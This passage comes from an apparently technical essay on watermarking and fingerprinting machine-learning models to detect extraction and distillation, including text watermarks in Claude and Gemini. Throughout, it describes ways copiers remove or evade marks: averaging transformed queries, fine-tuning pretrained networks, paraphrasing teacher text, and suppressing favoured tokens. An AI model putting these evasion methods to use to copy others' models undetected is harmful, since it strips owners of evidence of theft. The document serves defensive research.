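With Knockoff Nets, this reduced the matches to between 10% and 18%. The second surrogate for traffic signs was 97.3% accurate, compared with 98.4% for the victim. The figures were 71.0% and 74.6% for a 256-class object dataset, and 84.9% and 94.7% for CIFAR-10. The researchers concede that DAWN cannot protect a model from a copier with unlimited natural data. When a copier used PRADA with only a few real images, the second surrogate was too inaccurate to be useful. DAWN may therefore suit a medical classifier, whose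 inputs are hard to obtain, much better than a classifier of everyday photographs.

DAWN also relies on the copier not knowing what the right answer should be. This was a fair assumption about someone who sends random photographs to a bird classifier, but it is less safe for a copier who has a capable public model and can use it to filter out implausible replies. Szyller and colleagues tested one method of finding marked examples, which looks for unusual patterns inside the trained surrogate. It found only 67 of 250 on average and would have discarded about a quarter of the good data. The method did not check the labels against an independent source, so the result is little evidence of how well a copier with a second model would do.

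Ordinary training choices can weaken the mark too. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, cut the matches in one CIFAR-10 model from 92% to 25%, while accuracy fell only from 79% to 77%. Szyller and colleagues answer that the owner can raise the tolerance to 80%, and that a copier without labelled test data would struggle to know when to stop training. But a higher tolerance makes false matches more likely. With 250 triggers and ten classes, an independent model would pass at 80% tolerance about 1.7 times in a million. If the judge tried lists of that size for a million clients, each innocent developer could expect one or two false matches.

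Another difficulty is that each list is shorter when a copier uses many accounts. Szyller and colleagues calculate that for the 256-class model DAWN could cope with 35 colluding accounts while wrongly answering fewer than 1% of queries. Anthropic described campaigns against language models that averaged around 670 exchanges per account. A classifier's owner who faced the same pattern would get about three triggers per account at the highest marking rate in the DAWN experiments. The owner would have to link the accounts before pooling their triggers.

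Finally, the copier holds the whole transfer set and can program the surrogate's interface to recognise those inputs and change its answers. The judge can add noise to the triggers to prevent an exact match. Szyller and colleagues found that comparing a noisy query with 100,000 stored images took over seven seconds, too long for a public service. But they compared the query with every image in turn, and standard approximate search methods are far faster.

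### Entangled watermarks: tying the mark to the task

Jia and colleagues took the second approach. They found that triggers and normal images activate largely different neurons in an ordinary backdoored network. The network behaves almost like two models, and the copier's queries reach only one. Their method trains the network to use the same internal features for triggers and normal images, so that a surrogate which learns the task also learns the response to the triggers.

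The owner chooses a source class and a target class, for example the digits 1 and 9, then adds a small patch to pictures from the source class and labels them as the target class. Training alternates several normal batches with one that mixes these patched pictures, called triggers, with real pictures of the target class. On the mixed batches, an extra term in the training objective rewards the network for representing the two groups alike.

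That term is the soft nearest neighbour loss. For N points, each belonging to a group, it is

SNNL = −(1/N) Σᵢ log( Σ over j ≠ i in i's group of exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/T) ÷ Σ over all k ≠ i of exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/T) )

Here xᵢ is the network's internal representation of input i, and the temperature T sets how much distant points count. The fraction gives the share of a point's close neighbours that belong to its own group. If triggers and real pictures form separate clusters, the share is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0. If two groups of equal size are thoroughly mixed, the share is about a half and the loss is about 0.69. Since the owner wants mixing, training subtracts this quantity, summed over the layers, from the usual classification loss:

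total loss = classification loss − κ · Σ SNNL

A larger κ makes the mark more likely to survive and the classifier less accurate.

Jia and colleagues tested the method against a copier who knew the victim model's architecture and had all its training inputs but not their labels. The copier queried the victim model for labels and trained a new network on the labeled inputs. The table shows how often the surrogate gave the secret answer, minus the rate for an unmarked model.

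| Task | Ordinary backdoor | Entangled watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.3% | 65.7% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 9.0% | 58.1% |
| Spoken words | 3.6% | 41.7% |
| Clothing, with a deeper network | 5.7% | 24.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8.3% | 21.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.8% | 18.7% |

The mark lowered the victim's accuracy by 0.81 percentage points on average and by about three at worst. Even at the lowest of these match rates, the owner could claim the surrogate with 95% confidence after fewer than 100 queries.

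These are real improvements over the ordinary backdoor, but they shrink on harder tasks and deeper networks, and Jia and colleagues list larger tasks as an open problem. The results also vary widely between runs, with a spread of about 12 points either way on CIFAR-10, so some surrogates probably carried very little of the mark.

The 95% confidence is also far weaker than DAWN's, because it allows one false accusation in twenty. More queries may not improve it much, because all the triggers share a patch and a target label, so an independent model that matches one may match many. The method reduces this risk by placing the patch carefully and, optionally, by altering the triggers until an unmarked model is unlikely to confuse them with the target class.

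The scheme assumes that the copier doesn't know the trigger or the pair of classes. In one test the copier knew everything except the pair, guessed it, and trained the surrogate to keep those two classes apart. On handwritten digits, a wrong guess lowered the match rate from 41.6% to 30.1%, and a correct one to 0.1%. With ten classes there are 90 possible pairs, and Jia and colleagues argue that trying them all would take too much work to make stealing the model worthwhile, though it might not take much for a small classifier.

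### Many marks against many attacks

The inventors of a watermark usually choose the attacks they test it on. In *SoK*, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) instead ran the same large set of attacks against eleven schemes, including Adi and colleagues' abstract pictures, DAWN and entangled watermarks. An attack succeeded if it brought the mark below the detection threshold and lowered the model's accuracy by at most five percentage points. They set each threshold from measurements of unmarked models, allowing a 5% false positive rate.

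None of the eleven schemes withstood every attack. On CIFAR-10, the best attack on each scheme lowered accuracy by less than one point. On ImageNet, it lowered accuracy by about three points for entangled watermarks and at most two for the others. No single attack removed all the marks, but combinations of attacks did.

Lukas and colleagues designed an attack specifically for DAWN that removed its watermark on CIFAR-10. The copier sends several cropped or flipped versions of each image and averages the replies. If each version independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being marked, the chance that at least three out of five would be marked is about one in a hundred million, so the average would nearly always favour the right class.

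DAWN's countermeasure bases the hash on the victim's internal representation of the image, so that similar images should get the same decision. In the original tests on handwritten digits, this kept over 85% of marked examples consistent under small amounts of noise. Szyller and colleagues expected it to cope with rotations and similar changes too. The averaging attack still succeeded, but it needed several times as many queries.

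Entangled watermarks survived the attack that their inventors, Jia and colleagues, had tested, in which the surrogate starts from random weights. They failed when Lukas and colleagues started from a network already trained on other images and fine-tuned it on the victim's answers. This is consistent with Jia and colleagues' report that the watermark survives "transfer learning", because they used the term for a step after extraction. They first extracted a traffic-sign classifier, watermark included, and then adapted it to a second collection of traffic signs.

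Their version is more worrying for owners, because starting from a public pre-trained model is normal practice and needs less data. On CIFAR-10, a successful attack needed about 5,000 images this way, compared with about 20,000 when training from random weights. A copier might therefore remove the watermark by accident, having chosen this method only to save data.

Other schemes failed against different attacks. Blackmarks, which encodes its message in deliberately perturbed images, survived ordinary retraining but not adversarial training, which makes models resist small malicious changes to their inputs. A scheme that adds a secret noise pattern survived fine-tuning from a pre-trained network on ImageNet but not retraining from scratch. A watermark's survival of one extraction attack is therefore weak evidence that it will survive another.

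The comparison favoured the attackers in some respects. They knew which scheme the owner had chosen, and usually the victim's architecture. In the extraction attacks that used data from the victim's own domain, they also had all the training images, without labels. The results therefore don't show that an attacker without these advantages could remove every mark. But a generic defence would also have to withstand attackers who have them, and who are the most likely to produce a good surrogate.

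### Models that return images

Both repairs rely on class labels. DAWN needs a wrong class to return, and its false positive calculation needs a known number of classes. Models that transform photographs have no classes, and in experiments with Monet-style paintings and anime faces, the DAWN marks adapted for them did not last in the surrogates.

The attacker in *Good Artists Copy, Great Artists Steal* made useful copies without knowing the victim's architecture or having any of the paintings or drawings from which the victim had learned its style. In a study with 125 participants, ratings of the victims' and surrogates' pictures were equivalent within a small margin. The paper concludes that existing defences, including watermarks, do not extend to these models.

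A plausible explanation is that a classifier can memorise "this photograph is a lorry" as an isolated exception, whereas an image model learns a general way of transforming pictures. If 0.5% of its training examples are blurred or discoloured for no visible reason, the best general rule is to ignore them. Marks for such models probably have to affect every output consistently. Researchers have tried this with generated text, where a secret bias can affect every sentence.

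### Conflicts with other protections

Besides proving a model's origin, owners may need to use adversarial training to make it resist manipulated inputs, or differential privacy to protect its training data. Szyller and Asokan found in 2022 that methods of verifying ownership conflict with both techniques.

The conflict with differential privacy follows from its definition. Training is differentially private if adding or removing one example changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a tiny δ. The purpose is to stop a model from revealing whether it learned from a particular person's record, and a backdoor works only if the model remembers particular records. Suppose each trigger appears once in the training data with a label drawn at random from m classes. A model trained without the trigger would match its label with probability 1/m, so for the model trained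 with it

Pr(match) ≤ e^ε/m + δ

With ten classes and ε = 1, that limit is about 0.27. Fifty triggers would then give at most 14 matches on average, just short of the threshold of 15 in the earlier example, however carefully the owner chose them. With weaker privacy the limit soon has no effect, since at ε = 3 it is above 1. An owner can also repeat each trigger many times, but this weakens the privacy guarantee for that trigger. The limit applies to surrogates too, so a copier who can tolerate the loss of accuracy could use private training to suppress DAWN's mark.

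Adversarial training teaches a model to give the same answer to an input and to slightly altered versions of it, which works against watermarks made of isolated wrong answers among normal inputs. It can also make an independently trained model look like a copy. Frontier Stitching, one of the schemes that Lukas and colleagues tested, uses triggers that are images altered to fool a classifier, and trains the victim to label them correctly. An independent developer who uses adversarial training to make a model safer will teach it to label many of the same images correctly. On ImageNet, Lukas and colleagues had to require agreement on about 72% of the triggers to keep false positives at 5%.

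Adversarial training can also disturb dataset inference, which doesn't require a planted watermark. Dataset inference looks for signs that a suspect model has learned from the victim's training data, based on how far the data lie from the model's decision boundary. Adversarial training deliberately changes those distances.

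## Can a watermark in generated text reveal a distilled language model?

Watermarks in classifiers usually consist of a few isolated wrong answers, which a surrogate can easily fail to learn. A language model's watermark can run through a whole text, because any long answer contains hundreds of choices between equally suitable words. The owner can use a secret key to make these choices, which leaves a faint pattern. A surrogate trained on enough of this text picks up part of the pattern, and the owner can then look for it in the surrogate's output.

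In experiments, watermarks work well for detecting distilled models if the copier trains mainly on watermarked text and changes the student model little afterwards. But copiers can evade detection in several ways, including some steps a developer might take anyway.

### How a key tilts the choice of words

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Text watermarks change how that draw works.

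In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested two watermarking schemes. One splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list before the model draws each token. The split depends on a secret key and usually on the last few tokens, so it looks random to anyone without the key. The model then adds a constant δ to the score of every green token, which multiplies the odds of drawing a green token by e^δ. With δ = 2, a green share of 50% rises to 88%. But if a single red token has 99.9% of the probability because it is the only sensible continuation, the green share rises only from 0.1% to 0.7%. The watermark therefore appears mainly where the model has several plausible next tokens.

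Green lists distort the model's probabilities, which can make the text worse. A second family of schemes avoids this by replacing only the source of randomness. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *TextSeal*, describe a version in which the key and the preceding tokens give each candidate token v a number R_v between 0 and 1. The model picks the token with the highest value of

R_v^(1/p_v)

where p_v is the token's ordinary probability. Averaged over keys, each token wins exactly as often as p_v says it should. But the winners tend to have high numbers, and anyone with the key can recompute them. When two tokens are equally likely, the winner's number averages 2/3, compared with 1/2 in text written without the key.

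Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, the other scheme in Pan and colleagues' tests, works on the same principle. It draws several candidate tokens from the model and runs a knockout tournament between them, in which the key determines which token wins each round.

### What the student absorbs

A student model learns to predict the teacher's next token. If the teacher uses green-list words unusually often after "the", the student will learn to favour those words there too, even if the copier doesn't know about the watermark. Researchers call this inherited trace radioactivity.

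The student has to learn the watermark separately for each context, because the green list after "the" is unrelated to the green list after "a". Pan and colleagues found that students reproduced the watermark after contexts that were common in the training text and hardly at all after rare ones.

Detection therefore depends heavily on the window, the number of preceding tokens that the key uses. Pan and colleagues had a watermarked teacher, GLM-4-9B, write 200,000 question-and-answer pairs, trained a student on them, and scored the student's writing in batches of a million tokens. When the green list depended on two preceding tokens, the median p-value (the probability that a model without the watermark would score at least as high) was about 10⁻²³, overwhelming evidence of the watermark. With three preceding tokens, it rose to 0.14, and the evidence disappeared. SynthID-Text's watermark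 was already undetectable with two preceding tokens.

A shorter window makes the watermark easier for student models to learn but also easier for customers to notice, so the owner has to balance the two. At the extreme, the list of favoured words never changes, and favouring the same words throughout makes the text worse and the watermark easy to notice.

### Counting green tokens

Suppose the green list holds half the vocabulary, so that an independent model picks green tokens 50% of the time. The owner counts G green tokens among T tokens of the suspect's writing and computes

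z = (G − 0.5T) / √(0.25T)

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance. Now suppose a student has absorbed a little of the mark and picks green tokens 52% of the time.

- In 1,000 tokens it uses about 520 green ones, so z = 20/15.8, or about 1.3. An independent model would do as well about one time in ten.
- In 10,000 tokens it uses about 5,200, so z = 200/50 = 4. An independent model would do as well about once in 30,000 times.

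The excess of green tokens grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the noise grows only with its square root, so the owner can compensate for a weak trace by testing more text. If 51% of a student's tokens are green, the owner would need 40,000 tokens to reach a z of 4. The teacher's own text is far easier to recognise. If 88% of its tokens are green, 25 tokens give a z of about 3.8.

This test assumes that tokens are independent, but in practice they often aren't. A model that repeats a phrase also repeats its green tokens, and a model that quotes a watermarked prompt reproduces the watermark in it. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) measured the resulting error in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. When they prompted models that had never trained on watermarked text and scored the replies without correcting for repetition, the average p-value was below 10⁻³⁰,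 which would have falsely implicated the models' developers. The error can be corrected by counting each combination of context and token only once and skipping contexts that already appear in the prompt. With both corrections, the average p-value was close to 0.5, as expected for models that had not trained on watermarked text.

### How much the owner needs to know

Sander and colleagues also tested how detection depends on the owner's access. They had a watermarked Llama-2 model write 100,000 instructions with answers, mixed these in various proportions with unwatermarked ones, and fine-tuned Llama-1 on the result. The watermark was a green-list scheme with a window of two tokens. The table shows how much of the training data had to come from the watermarked teacher for detection.

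| Access to the suspect | Owner kept the text it gave the copier | Owner doesn't know which text the copier used |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | p below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% marked | p below 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked |
| Queries only | p below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked | p below 10⁻⁵ with about 10% marked |

If the owner has the suspect model's weights, they can feed it watermarked text and check which token it predicts at each point. This recreates the contexts in which a distilled model would have seen the watermark during training. If the owner can only query the suspect, detection depends on its answers happening to include those contexts. Using queries alone, Sander and colleagues generated about 1.5 million tokens from roughly 10,000 queries and scored 600,000 of those tokens.

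The bottom right cell describes the usual dispute, in which a copier has used many accounts and provides access to the model only through an interface. Owners can often do somewhat better because they keep some records. In tests with access to the weights and 5% marked data, p was around 10⁻⁶ when only a thousandth of the text in the owner's files had reached the student, and around 10⁻¹⁶ when a twentieth had.

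In the same experiments, several things weakened the trace. A second round of fine-tuning on text written by people raised the p-value from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. That is still strong evidence, but it would not have been if the trace had started out fainter. Training with a small adapter (a set of extra weights added to a frozen model) left a much weaker trace than training all the weights. Students trained on English showed the trace clearly in English, but the evidence was much weaker in one other language, with a p-value of about 10⁻².

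These results made watermarks look like a promising defence against distillation, but the copier in these experiments made little effort to avoid detection.

### What a copier can do about it

Pan and colleagues tested what copiers can do if they know or suspect that the text is watermarked. Such copiers can have another model rewrite the teacher's text before training, which keeps the content but changes most of the tokens. Ordinary rewriting weakened the watermark in every case where the student had inherited one, though strong green-list watermarks survived. Rewriting that was steered away from the teacher's favoured words removed even those.

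Depending on the watermark, ordinary rewriting lowered the student's score on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended answers, by 15% to 32%, and steered rewriting lowered it by 26% to 51%. The rewriting tool dates from 2023, so a copier who used a good current model would probably see a smaller drop.

In the third method, the copier trains the student on the unaltered text, estimates which words the watermark favours, and then makes the trained student less likely to choose them. Pan and colleagues did this without the owner's key or detector. The student kept its abilities, usually to within 5%, and the remaining evidence was too weak to justify accusing the copier.

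They describe the mark as thoroughly eliminated, but I think their figures support a weaker claim for the marks that are easiest to learn. When the green list depended on one preceding token, the median p-value after this treatment was about 0.10 for 10,000 tokens, 0.03 for 20,000 and 0.01 for 30,000.

A p-value shrinks this way when a small tilt remains. If the trend continued, 300,000 tokens would give a z of about 7, and Sander and colleagues scored twice that many tokens. An owner who scored enough text might therefore still catch this copier. The trend did not appear with wider windows.

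A copier can also weaken the mark without attacking it. When Pan and colleagues trained a student on text from several teachers, each with its own key, detection became harder as the number of teachers grew, while the student performed about as well. The marks of two teachers with exactly opposite green lists cancelled out. Opposite lists are artificial, but using several companies' models is an obvious choice for a copier.

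### Marks designed for students

If ordinary watermarks pass to students only by accident, an owner might do better with one made for the purpose. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, start from the green list but push hardest on the words a student is most likely to learn. Since the owner doesn't know the student, a stand-in model supplies the estimate. The push on token t is proportional to

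q_t · (1 − L) if t is green, and −q_t · L if t is red

where q_t is the stand-in's probability for t and L is its total probability for green tokens. Suppose "so" and "hence" are the green tokens, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01, and red tokens share the rest. Then L is 0.51, the push on "so" is about 0.245, and the push on "hence" is about 0.005. An ordinary green list would push both equally, and so would sometimes force an odd word into the text without teaching the student much.

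The test measures how often the suspect chooses green tokens after a set of n prepared contexts. If the owner has the weights, the probabilities can be read off directly. Otherwise the owner samples one token per context. Xu and colleagues bound the p-value by

p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

where g is the observed green share and γ the share expected by chance. For the student at 52%, this gives 0.45 after 1,000 contexts and 0.0003 after 10,000. The second figure is ten times the one from the z-score, because the bound is deliberately cautious.

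On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the new mark lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01 at the same teacher accuracy. It also outperformed the ordinary green list in dialogue and programming, including when the stand-in and the student had different architectures. However, a test with a threshold of 0.01 would still falsely implicate about one independent developer in a hundred. The mark also depends on the teacher's choice of tokens, so a copier should be able to weaken it by rewriting the text, as before.

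Accuracy may understate how much a strong mark worsens the answers customers get. Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, studied the related case of owners who train a green-list mark into their own model's weights. One such mark lowered accuracy on French test questions only from 64% to 61%, but an automated judge's average score for the model's French stories fell from 7.8 to 3.7. Hwang and colleagues point out that a test of a model can pool many answers, so the mark in each can be much sparser than one meant to identify a single text.

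*TextSeal* instead leaves the teacher's probabilities intact. Its basic scheme always produces the same answer for the same prompt and key, so TextSeal switches at random between two keys, and its detector scores each token under both. The detector also gives more weight to places where the model had several plausible next tokens. In 6,000 comparisons across five languages, people noticed no difference in quality. The *TextSeal* paper reports that the mark passes to students trained on a teacher's reasoning, but later work by some of the same researchers at Meta shows that the mark can be faint in such students.

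### Looking for the mark in gradients

In *Watermark Basins* (October 2026), Chang, Elsahar and colleagues trained student models on only 1,900 mathematical reasoning traces watermarked with TextSeal. They first tried the token-counting test of Sander and colleagues. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 29% of the students with a one-token window and 1.3% with a three-token window.

Their own test also needs nothing but the suspect's answers, and it doesn't count tokens. It works as follows:

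1. The owner has the teacher answer a set of questions under the real key, then again under each of 999 decoy keys that no customer's text has ever carried.
2. A small unmarked model, the probe, converts each set of answers into a gradient, the direction in which its weights would have to move to make those answers more likely.
3. The owner puts other questions on the same subject to the suspect, and converts its answers in the same way.
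4. The owner removes the directions that 43 ordinary models have in common, since these reflect the subject and the format.
5. The owner ranks all 1,000 keys by how closely their directions match the suspect's.

If the suspect model never learned from the marked text, the real key is no more likely than any decoy to come first among the 1,000 keys, so first place has a p-value of 0.001. This only works if the owner fixed the key beforehand. Otherwise, a dishonest owner could claim that whichever key came first was the real one.

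The guarantee also holds only on average over keys, but an owner may use a single key for years. At a nominal false positive rate of 5%, the median key wrongly flagged 4.3% of unmarked models and the worst key about 25%. Some of that spread is due to chance, but an owner should still test a key on many unmarked models before relying on it.

Chang and colleagues distilled 1,200 students using 24 starting models. At the 0.1% rate, the new test detected 79% of them with a one-token window and 45% with a three-token window. It mostly missed students that had failed to learn the mathematics, and the researchers conclude that a student can't evade the test without giving up the capability. The results for students based on Qwen3-8B-Base don't fit that conclusion. They solved 87% of the GSM8K problems, but the test detected only 24% of these students with the three-token window. Qwen3-8B-Base may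 have already known most of the mathematics and learned little from the teacher.

The next table shows the share of students detected using a three-token window at a false positive rate of 1%. A test no better than chance would detect about 1% of them. All the students started from the same three-billion-parameter model.

| Condition | Gradient test | Token counting |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject and same instructions as in training | 99% | 9% |
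| Teacher's text sampled with less randomness | 51% | 2% |
| Same subject, different instructions | 83% | 12% |
| Another mathematics collection (MATH) | 38% | 7% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 10% | 3% |
| Programming | 4% | 2% |
| General chat | 1% | 4% |
| After more training on code and science | 1% | 3% |
| After reinforcement learning on GSM8K | 93% | 0% |

So an owner who tests the wrong subject will find nothing, even if the student is a copy. If a rival advertises what its model is good at, the owner may be able to work out which subject to test. But the drop is steep even between two mathematics collections, and an owner usually won't know which problems the copier used.

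Unmarked data has a similar effect. With the total number of traces fixed, the gradient test did no better than chance when at most 10% were marked, but detected over 90% of students once 75% were. Sander and colleagues succeeded with 10% marked, but they trained their students on far more text and used the cruder, stronger kind of watermark.

Further training produced the most worrying result for owners. When the copier trained the students on another 1,900 traces on programming and science, none of them marked, detection fell to chance. The students were still useful, scoring 2.4 points higher on GSM8K and 2.6 lower on a harder mathematics test. Developers routinely train a model on several subjects in turn, so a copier could lose the visible mark this way without knowing it existed.

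The mark was still in the weights. A test that used them, along with the copier's own training traces, identified 95% of the same students. Chang and colleagues explain this by a "basin" around the marked student. A small step in one direction would erase the mark, but ordinary training mostly moves the weights in other directions. When the copier rewrites the teacher's traces before training, they again report that the mark is hidden in the answers but recoverable from the weights. A court order for the copier's weights would therefore help an owner much more than a better black-box test.

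### Reinforcement learning after distillation

Javaheri and colleagues expect a serious copier to follow distillation with reinforcement learning, which undid several defences based on altered answers. Chang and colleagues tested whether it also removes the watermark. They trained students further on school mathematics, logic puzzles or instruction following, rewarding correct results. The gradient test still detected every student at a false positive rate of 5%, but about half of those with the three-token window at 0.1%.

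A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning trains the student on its own answers and rewards correct ones however they are worded, which puts little pressure on the student to change its usual wording. Supervised training on text from another source directly replaces that wording.

But the experiment was small, with 10 to 20 students in each group, and the training was mild. It changed the students' GSM8K scores by between −1.4 and +2.4 points and barely moved their weights. A company seeking a large improvement would run reinforcement learning for much longer, and we don't yet know whether the mark would survive that.

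### When the student sees only scores

A watermark in the teacher's text can't pass to a student model that writes its own answers and gets only scores from the teacher. In *Radioactive Feedback*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) watermark the scores instead.

The owner picks several features in which good answers can differ, such as a program's quotation mark style or whether it solves a problem top down or bottom up, and secretly registers a preferred option for each. An answer that is good enough and uses the preferred option gets a small bonus, and one that uses the other option gets an equal deduction. Over thousands of scores, the student drifts towards the preferred options.

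In the main experiments, the adjustment was 5% of the scoring range. On a 100-point scale, a bonus for one answer and a deduction for another can change the gap between them by at most 10 points, so the watermark never reverses a larger difference in quality. The students' performance changed little, by between −0.3 and +2.1 percentage points.

When Li and colleagues marked one feature at a time, students chose the preferred option 6 to 65 percentage points more often than students trained on unmarked scores. When they marked four features at once, the shift was 8 to 15 points. The shift also appeared on problem sets the students had not trained on, at least within programming and mathematics.

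The owner can test a suspect model just by querying it, but has to compare it with a pool of models trained without the marked scores, because an independent model may happen to favor the same options. At a nominal false positive rate of 1%, the test detected all eight marked students and flagged none of the 40 unmarked models. These samples are small enough that the results are also compatible with a true detection rate of about 70% and a false positive rate of about 7%.

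A copier who learned of the scheme could presumably standardise quotation marks easily, but preferences between ways of solving a problem would be harder to spot and remove.

### The marks on Claude and Gemini

Text from two widely used model families now carries watermarks. Google DeepMind has used SynthID to watermark Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would watermark Claude's text.

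Anthropic watermarks Claude's text to comply with the EU AI Act, according to *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). The law requires providers to mark AI-generated content, and Anthropic applies the mark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it by region. The mark's stated use is to estimate how likely it is that Claude helped write a given text. Neither that page nor Anthropic's support article, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, mentions detecting distilled models, and there appears to be no public report of anyone using Claude's or Gemini's mark for that purpose.

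Anthropic could try to identify a model distilled from Claude's text, since it holds the watermark key. Its watermark is a version of SynthID-Text. Chang and colleagues' gradient test caught 96% of student models trained on text marked with SynthID, at a false positive rate of 1% and a three-token window, while token counting caught 8%. But the researchers chose the settings themselves and tested the students on the same subject they were trained on. Claude's key uses "a few words that come before", and the exact number of words could greatly affect the detection rate.

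The watermark is also weakest where copying may be most valuable. Anthropic explains that code and factual passages carry less of the watermark because they leave the model few free choices. For some older models, such as Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the watermark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control randomness. Copiers who get only summaries of Claude's reasoning may have another model expand them into full traces. Chang and colleagues note that this can recover much of the benefit of the original traces. Most of the words in the expanded traces would then come from a model without Claude's key.

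Outsiders can't yet check any of this. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, notes that AI companies guard their detectors and keys closely. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for regulators, journalists, researchers and some other groups. It is designed to test individual texts, and a student model's trace of the watermark is usually far too faint to detect that way. A judge would need the key, or an expert with access to it, to repeat an owner's test on hundreds of thousands of tokens.

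Even a clear watermark result would not show how a developer obtained Claude's text. The watermark contains nothing that identifies a customer or a conversation, so it can't show which account supplied the text. It also can't show that the developer queried Claude at all, because people publish text written or edited with Claude, and the developer may have collected it from the web.

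## Can a surrogate be recognised when nothing was planted?

An owner can't watermark answers that a copier has already collected. A fingerprint avoids this problem because it relies on traits the victim model already has. The owner looks for behaviour that a copy should share and an independent model should lack, then checks the suspect for it. Customers still get unaltered answers, and the copier has no planted signal to remove.

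How well fingerprints identify a copy depends on how the copier made it. Many studies start with stolen weights, which the thief then fine-tunes, prunes or compresses. Such a copy starts out identical to the victim, so it usually keeps the victim's quirks. A surrogate starts out as a different network and learns only from the victim's answers to the copier's queries. In published tests, fingerprints identify modified copies very well but surrogates much less reliably, except surrogates of some models that return a lot of detail with each answer.

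Most of these tests report an AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen copy scores higher than a randomly chosen independent model. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. An owner needs a low false positive rate, and at that rate a test with a middling AUC can miss most copies. Suppose the scores of copies and of independent models follow bell curves of equal width, and the owner sets the threshold so that the test wrongly flags 1% of independent models. The test would then catch about 72% of copies if its AUC were 0.98, but only about 9% if its AUC were 0.76.

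### Errors that only surrogates repeat

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. Many adversarial examples also fool models trained independently, so they are poor evidence of copying. In *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019) looked for a rarer kind, called conferrable, that leads the victim and its surrogates to the same wrong label, but not independent models. Such examples plausibly exist because a copier trains a model to match the victim's labels, including the wrong ones, while an independent developer trains one to match the true labels.

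The owner finds them in three steps:

1. Train 18 surrogates on data labelled by the victim, and 18 independent models on the true labels.
2. Take an ordinary image and adjust its pixels, within a small limit, to raise its conferrability score.
3. Keep the image if the score is at least 0.95.

The score for a target label is

conferrability = (share of surrogates that give the label) × (1 − share of independent models that give it)

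If even one of the 18 surrogates disagrees, the score is at most 17/18, or 0.944. An image therefore passes only if it fools all 18 surrogates and none of the independent models.

Surrogates and independent models are harder to tell apart when they come from outside the pool. At the tightest pixel limit, new surrogates gave the target label 85% of the time and new independent models 42%. At the loosest limit, the figures were 98% and 75%. Random guessing among ten classes would give 10%. Lukas and colleagues point out that many of the images lie between similar classes, such as cats and dogs, where any model that makes a mistake will probably make the same one. Models trained on the same data also tend to share weaknesses. An owner therefore can't calculate the false positive rate as if each match had a probability of 0.1, and has to measure it on real independent models. Lukas and colleagues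 required a match rate of between 63% and 87%, depending on the pixel limit.

With thresholds set this way, the method worked well against ordinary extraction. On CIFAR-10 it separated unseen surrogates from independent models perfectly (AUC 1.0). IPGuard, an earlier fingerprint that uses inputs close to the decision boundary, had an AUC of 0.63. Surrogates matched IPGuard's fingerprints 17.6% of the time, barely more than the 16.3% for independent models. The conferrable examples also still worked when the copier changed the architecture, received only top labels, or queried with similar images from another collection.

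Two attacks removed the fingerprint without making the surrogate less accurate. Adversarial training from scratch cut the match rate to about 15%, and the surrogate's accuracy was 89.8%, compared with 89.3% for the victim. In the other attack, the copier took a network pre-trained on other images and fine-tuned it using CIFAR-10 images as queries. That network exceeded 80% accuracy after one pass through the data, and Lukas and colleagues suspect that it needed too few updates to pick up the victim's errors. Starting from a pre-trained network also defeated entangled watermarks.

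The owner's pool of surrogates explains both failures. All 18 had the same architecture and were trained from scratch in the ordinary way, so the search found images that fool surrogates of that sort. Lukas and colleagues suggest including adversarial training in the search. That may help, but every new kind of surrogate in the pool adds a condition that each image must meet, and there may eventually be no images that meet them all. The owner also has to think of an attack before adding it, so the method defends against a list of attacks, although a longer list may cover most real copiers.

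### How far from the boundary?

IPGuard's inputs were so close to the boundary that retraining easily changed their labels. Inputs far beyond the boundary have the opposite problem, because independent models tend to change their labels too. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, tried to calculate the right distance. Their method, AnaFP, starts with an image that the victim classifies confidently and finds the smallest change δ that alters the label. It then moves further in the same direction, multiplying δ by a factor τ that has to satisfy

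1 + 2ε/(c‖δ‖) < τ < m/(2L‖δ‖)

The lower limit protects the fingerprint in copies. In it, ε is the most a copy's class scores may differ from the victim's at that input, and c is how steeply the victim's scores change at the boundary. The upper limit protects independent developers. In it, m is the original label's smallest lead in any independent model, and L is the fastest rate at which such a model's scores change.

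These limits would be a guarantee if the owner knew ε, m and L for every possible model. In practice, AnaFP estimates them from six copies and six independent models. When Yang and colleagues used cautious estimates of m and L, close to the worst values in the pool, no image satisfied both limits. They used the medians instead, which gave 56 usable fingerprints. But a median is wrong for about half the pool, so the formula is a sensible guide to choosing inputs but doesn't guarantee anything for a particular independent developer.

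AnaFP reached an AUC of 0.957 on CIFAR-10, but 100 of the 120 copies in that test were modified versions of the victim's weights and only 20 were distilled. The AUC was 0.756 for the distilled copies alone and 0.689 when the copier combined pruning with distillation.

The same group developed a second method for models that don't return classes. In Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *LiteGuard*, the owner learns each test input together with a small verifier, which computes

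v = σ(⟨w, y⟩)

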